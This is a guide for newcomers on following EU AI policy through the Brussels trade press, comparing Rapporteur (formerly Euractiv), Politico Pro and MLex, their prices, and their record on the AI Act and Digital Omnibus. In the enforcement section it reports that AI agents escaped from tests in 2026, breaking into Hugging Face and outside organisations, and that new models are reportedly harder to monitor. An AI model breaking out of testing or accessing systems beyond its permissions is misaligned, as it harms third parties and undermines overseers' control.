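# Using the Brussels trade press to follow EU AI policy as a newcomer

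## The outlets, the law-making process and the advice given to newcomers

The Brussels trade press is a small group of news outlets that cover European Union institutions for people who work on EU policy, such as officials, lobbyists, lawyers and analysts. Three matter most for artificial intelligence. Rapporteur, called Euractiv until 28 September 2026, covers EU politics and policy and has a technology section. Politico Europe covers similar subjects and sells organisations a service called Politico Pro. MLex sells news about regulation and legal risk, mainly to law firms, companies and public authorities.

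The biggest AI story of recent years in the Brussels trade press is the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that bans some uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems and puts separate obligations on companies that develop general-purpose models. People who want to work in AI governance in Europe often hear that they should follow the trade press to keep up with it. This takes time and can cost a lot of money, so the value of the advice depends on what these outlets add to official documents and free newsletters. Much of what they add comes from how the EU makes laws.

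### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes and publishes a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, must then agree on one text. EuroBrussels' *Understanding EU Policy and Legislation*, a career guide from a recruitment site for European affairs, describes the two as co-legislators. In Parliament, one or more committees take charge of the bill, and a member called the rapporteur steers it. In the Council, national officials go through the text in working parties, and COREPER, the committee of member states' ambassadors, prepares the Council's decision.

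Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed-door talks known as trilogues. They work from a four-column document that sets the three institutions' versions beside the draft compromise. Any deal they reach is provisional until COREPER endorses it and Parliament and the Council formally adopt it. The Commission and national authorities then implement the law by writing guidance, setting up the supervising bodies and starting enforcement.

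Some of the paper that this process generates is public and some is not:

| Stage | What the public can read | What usually stays among insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | The proposal and its supporting documents, on publication | Earlier drafts, and comments on them from other Commission departments |
| Parliament's position | The rapporteur's draft report, amendments, votes | Compromises still under discussion between the political groups |
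| Council's position | The agreed negotiating position | Many working-party papers, governments' comments, the discussion in COREPER |
| Trilogue | Announcements of a deal | The four-column document while talks go on, and each side's offers |
| Adoption | The votes and the final law | Very little |
| Implementation | Consultations and finished guidance | Early drafts, and the Commission's dealings with individual companies |

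The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026, shows which parts of EU law-making are harder to follow from outside. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, with the declared aim of making the Act simpler to apply and reducing paperwork for companies (Manis, 2026, *Bilanciare competitività e tutele nel Digital Omnibus sull'Intelligenza artificiale*). Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. These dates are free to find, but official pages alone make it harder to follow the seven months between the proposal and Parliament's vote, when governments and political groups were bargaining over which duties to postpone and for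 how long.

Trade reporters work in that interval, obtaining the unpublished papers or talking to people who have read them. *Von der Leyen builds spy watchtower*, the 3 December 2026 issue of Rapporteur's morning newsletter, Wax, is an ordinary example. Markus Ferber, a German member of Parliament and a lead negotiator on a capital markets law, told the outlet of a plan to put the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse under the EU's markets watchdog. Member states had agreed in October to leave the company out. A reader of that item knows where Parliament's negotiator and the Council are likely to clash well before any official document records the outcome.

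The gap remains after a law is adopted, because implementation, like negotiation, produces a mix of open and closed material. The AI Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, which Euronews covered in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such exchanges between a regulator and a company may leave no public document for months. The same newsletter covered the second meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside interests that advises on the law, but the Commission had also published its own notice of that meeting, held on 16 November.

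### The outlets in late 2026

Rapporteur (formerly Euractiv) dates from 1999 and has changed more than its rivals in the past three years. In *Pourquoi je dis au revoir à Euractiv*, a farewell to the old name, its journalists Wax and Ionta recall that Brussels nicknamed it the "Yellow Submarine" for its loud colours and perhaps because it often went unnoticed. They write that it had a reputation as an authority on EU policy, but that many people felt it had lost some of its competitive edge.

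Mediahuis, an Antwerp group that publishes *De Standaard*, *NRC* and the *Irish Independent*, bought Euractiv in May 2023. Tech.eu's *Mediahuis adds EU policy news brand Euractiv* (2023) quoted Mediahuis's chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, describing Euractiv as a trusted source for "EU policymakers, interest groups and other media", which is a fair description of the readers it wants. In October 2024 Euractiv began to charge some of them through Euractiv Pro, a subscription for policy professionals. According to The Fix's *Euractiv's new subscription strategy to expand its audience* (2024), the subscription combined specialist articles and newsletter briefs with Euractiv Intelligence, a tool for searching EU legislative documents and tracking what policymakers do. Free access to content was to continue.

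When Euractiv changed its name to Rapporteur, it also moved further towards relying on paying readers. EUalive's *Euractiv becomes Rapporteur* reports that the chief executive, René Moerland, announced the change on 28 September 2026 at the Bozar arts centre in Brussels. "Rapporteur" had been the title of the outlet's morning politics newsletter since 2025. According to EUalive, Moerland has told audiences that subscribers are the readers who matter, the company has given up income from EU-funded projects, and journalists from Politico and elsewhere have replaced most of the old newsroom. The company has also wound down its network of national franchises, from Bulgaria to Italy, which published under the Euractiv name in their own languages.

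EUalive has a stake in this story because it used to be Euractiv Bulgaria and advertises its free journalism as the alternative to a paywall. That is a reason to discount its tone somewhat, but the direction it describes is not in dispute. Wax and Ionta also write of a transformed newsroom, now 50 journalists and editors, and a redesigned business model. *Why Euractiv is giving up a 25-year-old name*, published by INMA, a trade association for news publishers, also mentions rebuilt technology. Moerland put the case differently, telling Smith (2026) in *Euractiv relaunches as ‘Rapporteur’ in Brussels* that the rebrand marks a commitment to journalism and that a European owner is an advantage in a market where the main competitor has its roots in Washington.

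The best-known product, the morning newsletter, covers general news, so a newcomer who signs up only for that will learn a lot about Brussels but rather little about the AI Act. The 3 December issue, which can be read in a web browser, had headline items on a new intelligence unit in the Commission, visas for Russians and a German threat over the EU budget, but none on AI. The site has a separate technology section, alongside sections for agriculture, health, energy and defence, and Euractiv had run a specialist newsletter, the Tech Brief, since 2019.

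Politico Europe launched in 2015 as a joint venture between the American company Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer, which now owns all of Politico. Smith writes that it had rapid success in the Brussels market. In the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership*, the company says its readers include public and private thought leaders and decision-makers. The general site is free. Politico Pro, a separate product for organisations that "need to track policy developments in real-time", provides daily newsletters, alerts and longer analysis.

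The selling point is early access. Politico's *The one-stop-shop solution for policy professionals*, a sales page from 2022, promised subscribers exclusive content before the public saw it and a policy-tracking platform that each client could adapt. It gave a figure of more than 100 journalists across Brussels, London, Paris and Berlin. The comparison with Rapporteur's 50 is rough because Politico's figure is old, comes from marketing and covers four cities, but Politico was clearly the larger operation.

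Some of Politico's AI reporting appears on its Pro site. In October 2026, for example, Mathieu Pollet and Pieter Haeck reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the story for free and linked to the original on the Pro site. Older recommendations often mention Morning Tech, Politico's daily technology newsletter, but newsletters often change their names and terms, so readers should check Politico's current list first.

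MLex, which belongs to the legal information company LexisNexis, is the most specialised of the three and the least visible to outsiders. Its readers have money at stake in what a regulator does next, such as a law firm with a client under investigation or a company deciding whether to change a product. Competition law is a large part of its work. When MLex hired another competition correspondent in May 2025, *MLex hires Ferrari to cover European competition* (Roush, 2025) named five colleagues already on that beat in Brussels and London.

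MLex became known for its AI coverage by hiring one reporter, Luca Bertuzzi, as senior AI correspondent in June 2024. Bertuzzi had joined Euractiv in April 2021 and, as technology editor, ran a team of four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to MLex's staff profile, *Luca Bertuzzi*. When the EU reached its deal on the AI Act in December 2023, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist introduced Bertuzzi to podcast listeners as someone "widely regarded as the leading source of information and analysis" on the negotiations. In a note to staff, which Talking Biz News published, MLex's managing editor credited the new hire with being consistently ahead of the competition on the Act for two years. In March 2026, Bertuzzi announced a move to Euronews as chief political correspondent (Roush, 2026, *MLex’s Bertuzzi departing for Euronews*). The Euronews article of 2 August on the enforcement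 of the model rules carries Bertuzzi's byline.

Advice given between 2021 and 2023 to read Euractiv on the AI Act was largely advice to read Bertuzzi, a reporter who has since worked for MLex, which is paywalled, and then for a general broadcaster. Journalists tend to take their sources and background knowledge with them when they move, so an outlet's record on AI from three years ago is weak evidence of its strength today. A newcomer may do better to find out who covers AI now, and where, than to choose an outlet by its reputation.

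Contexte, EUobserver and Euronews also come up regularly. Contexte is a French subscription service that follows legislation in Paris and Brussels in detail. EUobserver has covered EU affairs since 2000. It is a non-profit funded by memberships, with a reduced rate for people under 25 and group access for NGOs, agencies and consultancies. Euronews writes for a general audience, but its staff now includes Bertuzzi, an experienced AI Act reporter.

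### What the career guides recommend

Given the trade press's reputation, there is surprisingly little published advice for newcomers on using it to follow EU AI policy. EuroBrussels comes closest to the usual recommendation. It advises readers to follow Euractiv (still under the old name), Politico Europe and EUobserver, and to review the *Official Journal*, policy briefs and legislative proposals regularly. But it is a general guide to EU careers, and it does not discuss AI, explain how the outlets differ, or mention Politico Pro or MLex.

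Guides specific to AI policy recommend sources other than the trade press. *Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy* (2023), a list on an effective altruism forum, includes five newsletters but no trade outlets. Two of the newsletters are about Europe: Risto Uuk's on the AI Act and Charlotte Stix's on European AI policy. The others are Jack Clark's *Import AI*, Rory Gillis's newsletter on the governance of emerging technologies and Simeon Campos's *Navigating risks*. The list also suggests short explainers on how the EU works, most of them a few minutes long.

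*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), posted on the same forum four months later, starts from the problem that the trade press claims to solve. Its anonymous author, who has a strong network in the field and reports having given career advice to dozens of people, often meets would-be policy workers who do not understand how Brussels works or what is "the talk of the town". The post recommends that they read a set of introductions to the institutions and the newsletters by Uuk and Stix. The reading list includes neither Euractiv nor Politico, although one of the post's links for further detail on how the new AI Office will work goes to a Euractiv article.

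Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, describes its programme in a funding appeal for 2026. About 50 fellows a year take part in an eight-week reading group with guest speakers and a week of meetings in Brussels. The strongest then take paid six-month placements in think tanks, governments and international organisations. By Talos's own count, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 moved into relevant roles. To help people keep up with knowledge at the frontier of AI policy, which it calls "tacit and incredibly fast-moving", Talos offers an alumni network of more than 100 professionals, with regular talks and events. The pace of change could also be a reason to subscribe to a news outlet. Talos names none in the appeal, but a request for donations wouldn't normally include a reading list, and fellows may well hear about the trade press from speakers or on placement.

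None of these four sources recommends MLex or Politico Pro by name. One likely reason is that both sell chiefly to organisations, so most readers of a guide for job seekers could not buy them. People already in the field may give different advice in conversation, since many of them read these services on an employer's account. Timing may be another reason, because the two AI-specific guides appeared while the AI Act was nearing adoption. At that point, a beginner could learn most of what mattered about a single, much-discussed law from a free newsletter. Uuk's newsletter still comes out every two weeks from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but it now also has to cover enforcement, amendments and international talks.

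One view is that a newcomer should read the trade press from the start, because the decisions that shape a law are made before the official text appears, and because people who work on the law will assume that everyone has seen the morning's story. The other is that a newcomer should begin with official documents, free newsletters and whatever the trade outlets publish for free, and add the paid services once an employer provides them. Both sides can accept that the trade press gets important information first. They disagree about how much an early report is worth to someone who cannot yet act on it, how much of it reaches free readers a few days later, and whether EU policy people read the same outlets.

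## The case for reading the trade press: what it revealed about the AI Act

The reason to read the trade press from the start is timing. A think tank or campaign group that wants to change a clause has to reach the negotiators while the clause is still open, which may be only a few days. It needs to know the current wording, which governments object and when the next meeting is. Specialist reporters often publish this information before the institutions do. Someone who waits for the official text may understand the law very well by then but have missed the chance to contribute to it.

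If this is right, trade reporters should have reported developments in the AI Act before both officials and general news outlets did, and early enough for an outsider to use the information. Their record is strong for the negotiations of 2023 and early 2024, and more mixed after that.

### The dispute over foundation models

By autumn 2023 the trilogues had reached foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that power products like ChatGPT. Negotiators had made progress on a tiered system with stricter requirements for more powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's briefing, attributed the reversal to pressure from AI companies in those countries.

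Euractiv reported on Friday 10 November that French opposition, supported by Germany and Italy, had put the entire law in danger. That day Parliament's representatives walked out of a negotiating meeting. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, confirmed this on the record the following Wednesday, when he spoke to the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. He recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room, he put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

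The three governments set out their position in a non-paper, an informal document that governments circulate without committing themselves to it. Reuters, a general news agency, was the first to report it. Writing from Berlin on 18 November, Rinke (2023) reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* that the three wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) followed a day later. Table.Media, a German publisher of professional briefings, published *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) on 20 November.

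Reuters reported on the paper first, but Euractiv was the better guide to what would happen next. Reuters wrote that the agreement should speed up the European negotiations. Euractiv quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called it "a declaration of war", and the talks stayed stuck. Nine days after the Reuters story, Agence Europe, a daily bulletin for EU professionals, reported in *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* that negotiators had ended another technical meeting without progress on foundation models.

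The trade coverage also gave details that someone drafting a response would need. Euractiv explained that the three governments wanted no sanctions at first, and would allow them later only after systematic breaches of the codes and a study of what had gone wrong. It also reported that on 21 November a Council working party would discuss the issue and members of Parliament would hold their own meeting before a dinner with the Council presidency and the Commission. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* described what the codes would require, including technical data sheets on each model and the results of bias studies. The three countries wanted the law to focus on AI systems and their uses, leaving the underlying models to the codes.

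Outside groups did act in time. About ten days after the breakdown, Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued for a middle ground between the two sides. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, recorded that AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November, eight days before the next trilogue. By then the Commission had offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

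The deal of 8 December kept binding duties for general-purpose models, but it is hard to say how much the letters contributed. The letters also cannot be credited entirely to the trade press, because Mozilla and well-connected experts have their own contacts. Trade press readers did have a measurable head start. Fortune (2023) explained the dispute to general business readers on 27 November, 17 days after Euractiv's first report. Fortune's readers still had nine days before the trilogue, but the meetings of 21 November were over. Reuters readers were at most eight days behind Euractiv's.

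A newcomer could also have read too much into the coverage. "The entire law is at risk" accurately described what negotiators feared on 10 November, but they reached a deal four weeks later. Negotiators are often poor judges of how their talks will end, and some have reasons to sound gloomy.

Euractiv remained an important source during the final talks. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* cited its report that talks on foundation models had moved forward while police uses of AI were holding up the deal. The article also cited a document seen by Reuters for the terms on general-purpose models, which would have the Commission keep a list of models posing a "systemic risk" and require developers to publish summaries of their training content. After the deal, IAPP called Euractiv's Luca Bertuzzi "a window into the process".

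### The leak of January 2024

The December deal was a political agreement, and officials then spent weeks turning it into legal text. Although the law was widely described as finished and the institutions had announced its main points, companies, campaigners and most national experts could not check the wording.

In mid-January Bertuzzi reported that officials had to complete the text by Monday 22 January, that a Council working party would take it up that Wednesday, and that the ambassadors in COREPER would vote on 2 February. Governments received the text on the afternoon of Sunday 21 January, about three days before the working party met. Bertuzzi reported that their experts could not analyse all of it and would have to concentrate on the key articles.

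On the Monday, Bertuzzi put the 892-page four-column document online, calling this a "rather unprecedented decision" and citing "the massive public attention" to the law. Shortly afterwards, Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament, shared a 258-page consolidated version. The IAPP published a first analysis of the texts as a developing story.

The leak came 11 days before COREPER's vote, while France was still considering whether to gather enough governments to block the law, in the hope of winning concessions on foundation models. On 2 February the ambassadors backed the text unanimously. Parliament voted in March, and the *Official Journal* published the law on 12 July, almost six months after the leak. The 11 days before COREPER's vote were the most useful part of that lead, because afterwards an outsider could use the text to prepare for the law but had very little prospect of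 changing it.

This is the best single example in favour of the trade press, but it is a weak argument for paying for a subscription, because Bertuzzi gave the document away. Euractiv had not yet begun to charge for a professional service. The shorter version, which was far easier to read, came from a parliamentary adviser. A newcomer who followed those two people online had the text as soon as most subscribers to any publication.

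### How to read a leaked draft

A leak is useful only to a reader who knows what kind of document it is. Three of the four columns in the 892-page file held texts that were already public. Only the fourth, the draft agreement with changes marked, was new. Someone who searched the file for a phrase and quoted the first result might have quoted a demand that Parliament had since dropped. Caroli's version avoided that problem but was less useful for seeing which side had given way.

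Who wrote a draft affects how far a reader can rely on it. The three institutions wrote the fourth column jointly. The non-paper of November 2023 was a request from three governments out of 27, and most of what they asked for on foundation models did not become law. A Commission working draft falls somewhere between these, because it comes from the institution that will make the proposal but the commissioners have not approved it.

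What can still change in a draft law depends on the stage it has reached. By January 2024 the main compromises were settled, and governments could only accept the package or try to block it. Lawyers still tidied the wording and renumbered the articles before publication, so notes made from the leak soon went out of date. For example, the duty on governments to give their AI authorities enough money and staff moved from Article 59 of the draft to Article 70 of the law.

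On the day of the leak, Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, reported that the law would generally apply 24 months after it entered into force, with exceptions. He highlighted one that had attracted little public notice, which was that duties for high-risk systems would start only after 36 months. But Article 113 of the adopted law gives 36 months only to high-risk AI covered by Article 6(1), which mostly means AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Other high-risk uses, which Annex III lists, got the general 24 months.

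The Digital Omnibus then moved both dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The table counts months from 1 August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force.

| Rules | First reading of the leak | Article 113 as adopted | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 6 months | 6 months (2 February 2025) | Already applied |
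| General-purpose models | 12 months | 12 months (2 August 2025) | Already applied |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 36 months | 24 months (2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 36 months | 36 months (2 August 2027) | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for screening job applicants would have aimed for August 2027 if it had planned from the first reading. That was a year late under the law as adopted. The Omnibus then moved the deadline to four months after August 2027, so the mistaken date ended up closer to the actual deadline than the original law's date was.

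The draft already had the 24-month rule and exceptions to it, so the first reading probably applied one exception to the whole high-risk category, although a late change in the text could also explain the difference. Either way, a careful reader would have gone to the clause on application dates, followed its cross-reference to see which systems it covered, and checked again after each vote. That takes perhaps half an hour and is a better use of a newcomer's time than reading all 892 pages.

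### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The trade press had less of an advantage on the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published two drafts in late 2024, a third on 11 March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025. A newcomer needed only the Commission's website to read and comment on the drafts. Reporters could still add news of lobbying and delays, and some may have seen versions early.

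Drafts of both parts of the Digital Omnibus, one on data law and one on AI, had leaked by early November 2025, ahead of official publication on the 19th. *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts*, on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, linked to copies on netzpolitik.org, a free German news site that covers digital rights. A subscription service may have had the drafts first, but the copies that lawyers passed around came from a site outside the Brussels trade press.

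Law firms soon published free analyses of the draft. CMS published its summary, *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (2025), on 10 November. Among other things, the draft gave developers of generative AI already on the market an extra year to add machine-readable watermarks to their output. *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* (2025), an overview from Addleshaw Goddard, reported alarm among privacy activists and a warmer response from AI developers. The version on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, mentions an open letter that noyb, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and European Digital Rights sent to the Commission on 11 November, eight days before the official proposal.

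The leaked draft, however, was a poor guide to the most important change to the AI Act. Companies had been asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the high-risk rules. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), also from 10 November, said in its headline that there would be no such pause, and described a draft that merged data laws without shifting the AI rules. Nine days later, the official proposal included a delay. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the Commission tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months.

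Table.Media may have described its draft correctly and still left readers with the wrong expectation. The document was one institution's working draft, at an earlier stage than the text Bertuzzi had published in 2024, so much more of it could change. Even the official version was only the starting point for months of negotiation, including a failed trilogue in April 2026, before the new dates became law.

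### Enforcement in late 2026

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests at two companies that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers.

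Two days later Euractiv published an exclusive by Maximilian Henning, which appeared in French as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and reported an interview with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. Virkkunen would not say which companies had received the requests but said they covered protection of models against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how people use a model after release. The Commission had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv labelled the story Pro, its paid tier.

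General news outlets named the companies. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German financial wire story, reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Rhein-Zeitung, a regional newspaper in Koblenz, ran the news that afternoon under the same headline, *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Virkkunen discussed the requests the same day in remarks to the AI Act's scientific panel, published on the Commission's website. By then, Euractiv's subscribers had known the main subjects for more than six weeks.

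Bertuzzi took the story further on 14 October in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Three days later, Constantin's free account, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), summarised the main points. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, the AI Office had found them insufficient, and lawyers doubted whether the Act covered incidents during testing, because it exempts research.

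Rapporteur (formerly Euractiv) returned to the story in November, when Henning reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's free summary of the article, officials were also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) noted in another free summary, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

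General outlets therefore broke two of the biggest developments, the names of the companies and the plan for formal cases, while the trade press was first to report that enforcement had begun. One explanation is that AI has become major news. In 2023 few general newsrooms gave a reporter months to follow a Council working party. An EU fine of up to 3% of an American AI company's yearly sales would matter to investors everywhere, so Bloomberg has good reason to pursue the story. Bertuzzi's move to Euronews probably helped too.

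Early news of enforcement is also less useful to most newcomers than early news of a bill. In November 2023 an outside group could propose different wording to negotiators who were still choosing between versions, but a confidential request to Anthropic isn't open to public comment. Campaigners can still press for tougher action. In an open letter that Uuk covered in November, several groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Because they were asking for a general policy, it made little difference whether they had learned of the requests in August from Euractiv or in October from a newspaper in Koblenz. But for a lawyer advising a company that might receive the next request, six weeks' notice could be worth the price of a subscription.

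## The case for starting with free sources: prices, paywalls and substitutes

There is a strong case for students and people between jobs to start with free sources. Paid services set their prices for organisations such as law firms, which can treat a subscription as a business expense, and most of what these services report about AI policy is available free within days. News about the AI Act is also written for readers who already know the Act, so someone who has never opened it will usually learn more from an hour with the text than from an hour of reporting on the latest dispute about it.

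Experienced people also use a lot of free material. *What Our Experts Are Reading and Listening to in 2026* (Seeling, 2025) lists 13 recommendations from ten experts at interface, a European think tank on technology policy. Most are newsletters and podcasts, and none is Politico, Euractiv or MLex. The experts may still read the trade press, since they may have office subscriptions and people tend to leave obvious sources out of their recommendations. But a newcomer could follow most of their list for free.

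### What the services cost

The price of Politico Pro depends on the number of users and policy areas. For example, a contract in a public register gave two people at the Czech broadcasting regulator access to three policy areas, including technology, from September 2025 to August 2026. The standard rate was €11,000, but a "preferred" rate of €7,750 applied until 5 September, which suggests the standard rate is negotiable. Each extra user would cost €3,875.

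Larger buyers pay more. The UK Department for Business & Trade's *Politico Pro Subscription Renewal DBT* (2025) records a contract worth €26,794 for about 21 months of EU and UK policy coverage. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, agreed a framework contract worth €280,000 (*Purchase of Subscription to Politico Pro*, 2024).

Some buyers keep what they pay secret. When someone asked the Council of the European Union what it paid for Politico, its secretariat released invoices for 2016 to 2024 but blacked out the prices as commercially sensitive. The applicant replied that two EU advisory bodies had disclosed what they paid (Council of the European Union, *Public access to documents*, 2025).

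When Pro launched in Europe, its smallest package covered five users and one policy area (Turvill, *Politico introduces paid-for ‘professional’ subscription services to Europe five months after launch*, 2015). A year later the average subscription cost about €7,000, according to Digiday's *Politico expands subscription service in Europe*. The Czech price is close to that, but one small contract is weak evidence of today's average.

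MLex appears to be more expensive, and it offers a trial without showing a price. The UK's competition authority, the CMA (2024), agreed to pay £67,523 for two years. Contracts Finder (2025), a British government register, lists a three-year contract worth £64,188 for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *C20252550 Information Management-MLex subscription* (2026) records another three-year contract, so the regulator evidently found the service worth keeping. Neither priced entry gives the number of users, so the cost per reader could be modest.

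Rapporteur (formerly Euractiv) is the only one of the three known to have designed a subscription for private readers. In 2024 it launched Euractiv+ alongside Euractiv Pro, and individuals could buy Euractiv+ by the month or year. René Moerland told The Fix that Euractiv+ was for people with a general interest in the EU. The interview didn't include prices, and the terms may have changed with the outlet's name, so readers may want to check the current offer and whether it includes the technology coverage.

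Agence Europe's *Subscriptions 2026* lists a single-reader licence at €2,130 a year. Even a trade publication that sells to individuals can be too expensive for most people looking for a first job.

| Service | Buyer and terms | Price | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico Pro | Czech broadcasting regulator, two users, 2025–26 | €7,750 | €7,750 |
| Politico Pro | UK Department for Business & Trade, 2025–27 | €26,794 | €15,300 |
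| MLex | UK competition authority, 2024–26 | £67,523 | £33,800 |
| MLex | Ofcom, 2022–25 | £64,188 | £21,400 |
| Agence Europe | One reader, 2026 | €2,130 | €2,130 |
| Rapporteur | Individual or professional subscription | Check with the outlet | Not available |

Pricing by users and policy areas lets a publisher charge a multinational more than a small charity. A cheap individual licence would probably undermine this, because a large organisation could buy one and pass the articles around. To prevent such sharing, the Czech contract requires users to have an email address at the regulator's own domain and bars them from sharing passwords or forwarding articles outside the organisation. A job seeker with a private email address would not qualify, and could not simply buy access at the €3,875 rate, which only adds a person to an existing contract.

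### Access without a personal subscription

Less specialist AI reporting is free now than during the AI Act negotiations. Bertuzzi's move to MLex in June 2024 put the work of the best-known reporter on the Act behind a paywall, and a staff note published by Talking Biz News (2024) shows that MLex was building a whole team to cover AI. Euractiv introduced its own subscriptions four months after his move. Bertuzzi's later move to Euronews has reversed some of this, but a newcomer today can't expect to get for free what Euractiv's readers got in 2023.

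People usually get access to paid news services through their employer. The European Committee of the Regions' *Data Protection Notice* (2025) covers subscriptions to outside news services for the staff and members of that body, which represents local and regional authorities. At the Council, the communications department buys subscriptions for users across the institution and arranges their access. A new trainee can ask whether their employer has a similar arrangement and whether it covers trainees. Students can ask their university library. Many law schools buy legal databases from MLex's owner, LexisNexis, but a licence for those may not include MLex.

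MLex also offers a 14-day free trial, which is worth saving for a busy fortnight. A trial that began on 27 April 2026 would have covered the collapse of the Digital Omnibus talks and the deal that followed.

Several free newsletters cover the same topics from different perspectives. Besides Risto Uuk's *EU AI Act Newsletter*, they include the *AI Bulletin* from the digital rights organisation CDT Europe, *Digital Politics* by the journalist Mark Scott, and the *EDRi-gram* from European Digital Rights. Public events can also help. The Parliament streams most of its committee meetings, so a newcomer can watch members question officials and companies.

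Official documents are easier to find than they were in 2023. The Commission now runs an AI Act Service Desk and a Single Information Platform. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who spoke publicly about the 2023 walkout, keeps a collection of papers on the Omnibus. iubenda, a company that sells compliance software, called his collection "the deepest public archive of documents from all three institutions" in its blog post *AI Omnibus deal looks close, with one open question*.

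### The failed trilogue of April 2026

The Digital Omnibus talks are an example of what readers could learn with and without a subscription. Negotiators met on Tuesday 28 April 2026 for what was supposed to be the final trilogue, and gave up after 12 hours, early on Wednesday. MLex had a story online at 09:40 Brussels time, *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Everyone could read its opening lines, which gave the result, the main dispute and the expected timing of the next meeting, but only subscribers could read the rest.

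Free coverage followed the same day, when The Next Web (2026) quoted an official from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, confirming that there was no agreement. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, written before the end of April, covered what companies most needed to know. The institutions already agreed on postponing the high-risk rules, but the original deadline of 2 August 2026 would still apply to uses such as recruitment unless they finished the law in time.

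On Thursday 30 April the Council's secretariat prepared the ambassadors for another round with a note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026). The note is now on the Council's website, but it is marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation, so outsiders may not have been able to read it that week.

Readers who relied on the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* waited until Monday 4 May 2026 for issue #101, which summarised reports by Pieter Haeck of Politico and Maximilian Henning of Euractiv.

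| Date | Source | Explanation of the failure | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April, 09:40 | Bertuzzi, open lines | How the Act interacts with laws for particular sectors | In around two weeks |
| 29 April | The Next Web | Whether to exempt high-risk AI in consumer products | In May |
| 30 April | Council of the European Union, restricted note | Which product laws to move to a different part of the Act, with four options for a compromise | 6 May |
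| 4 May | Future of Life Institute | Machinery and medical devices, with the positions of parties and governments | No date set |

The dispute is hard to follow without some knowledge of the Act. Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as machinery and medical devices. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the requirements can apply only through the sector's own rules. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the Section A laws to Section B. A reader who knew this could work out from MLex's free lines what manufacturers stood to gain, which a subscriber without that background might have missed even after reading the full article.

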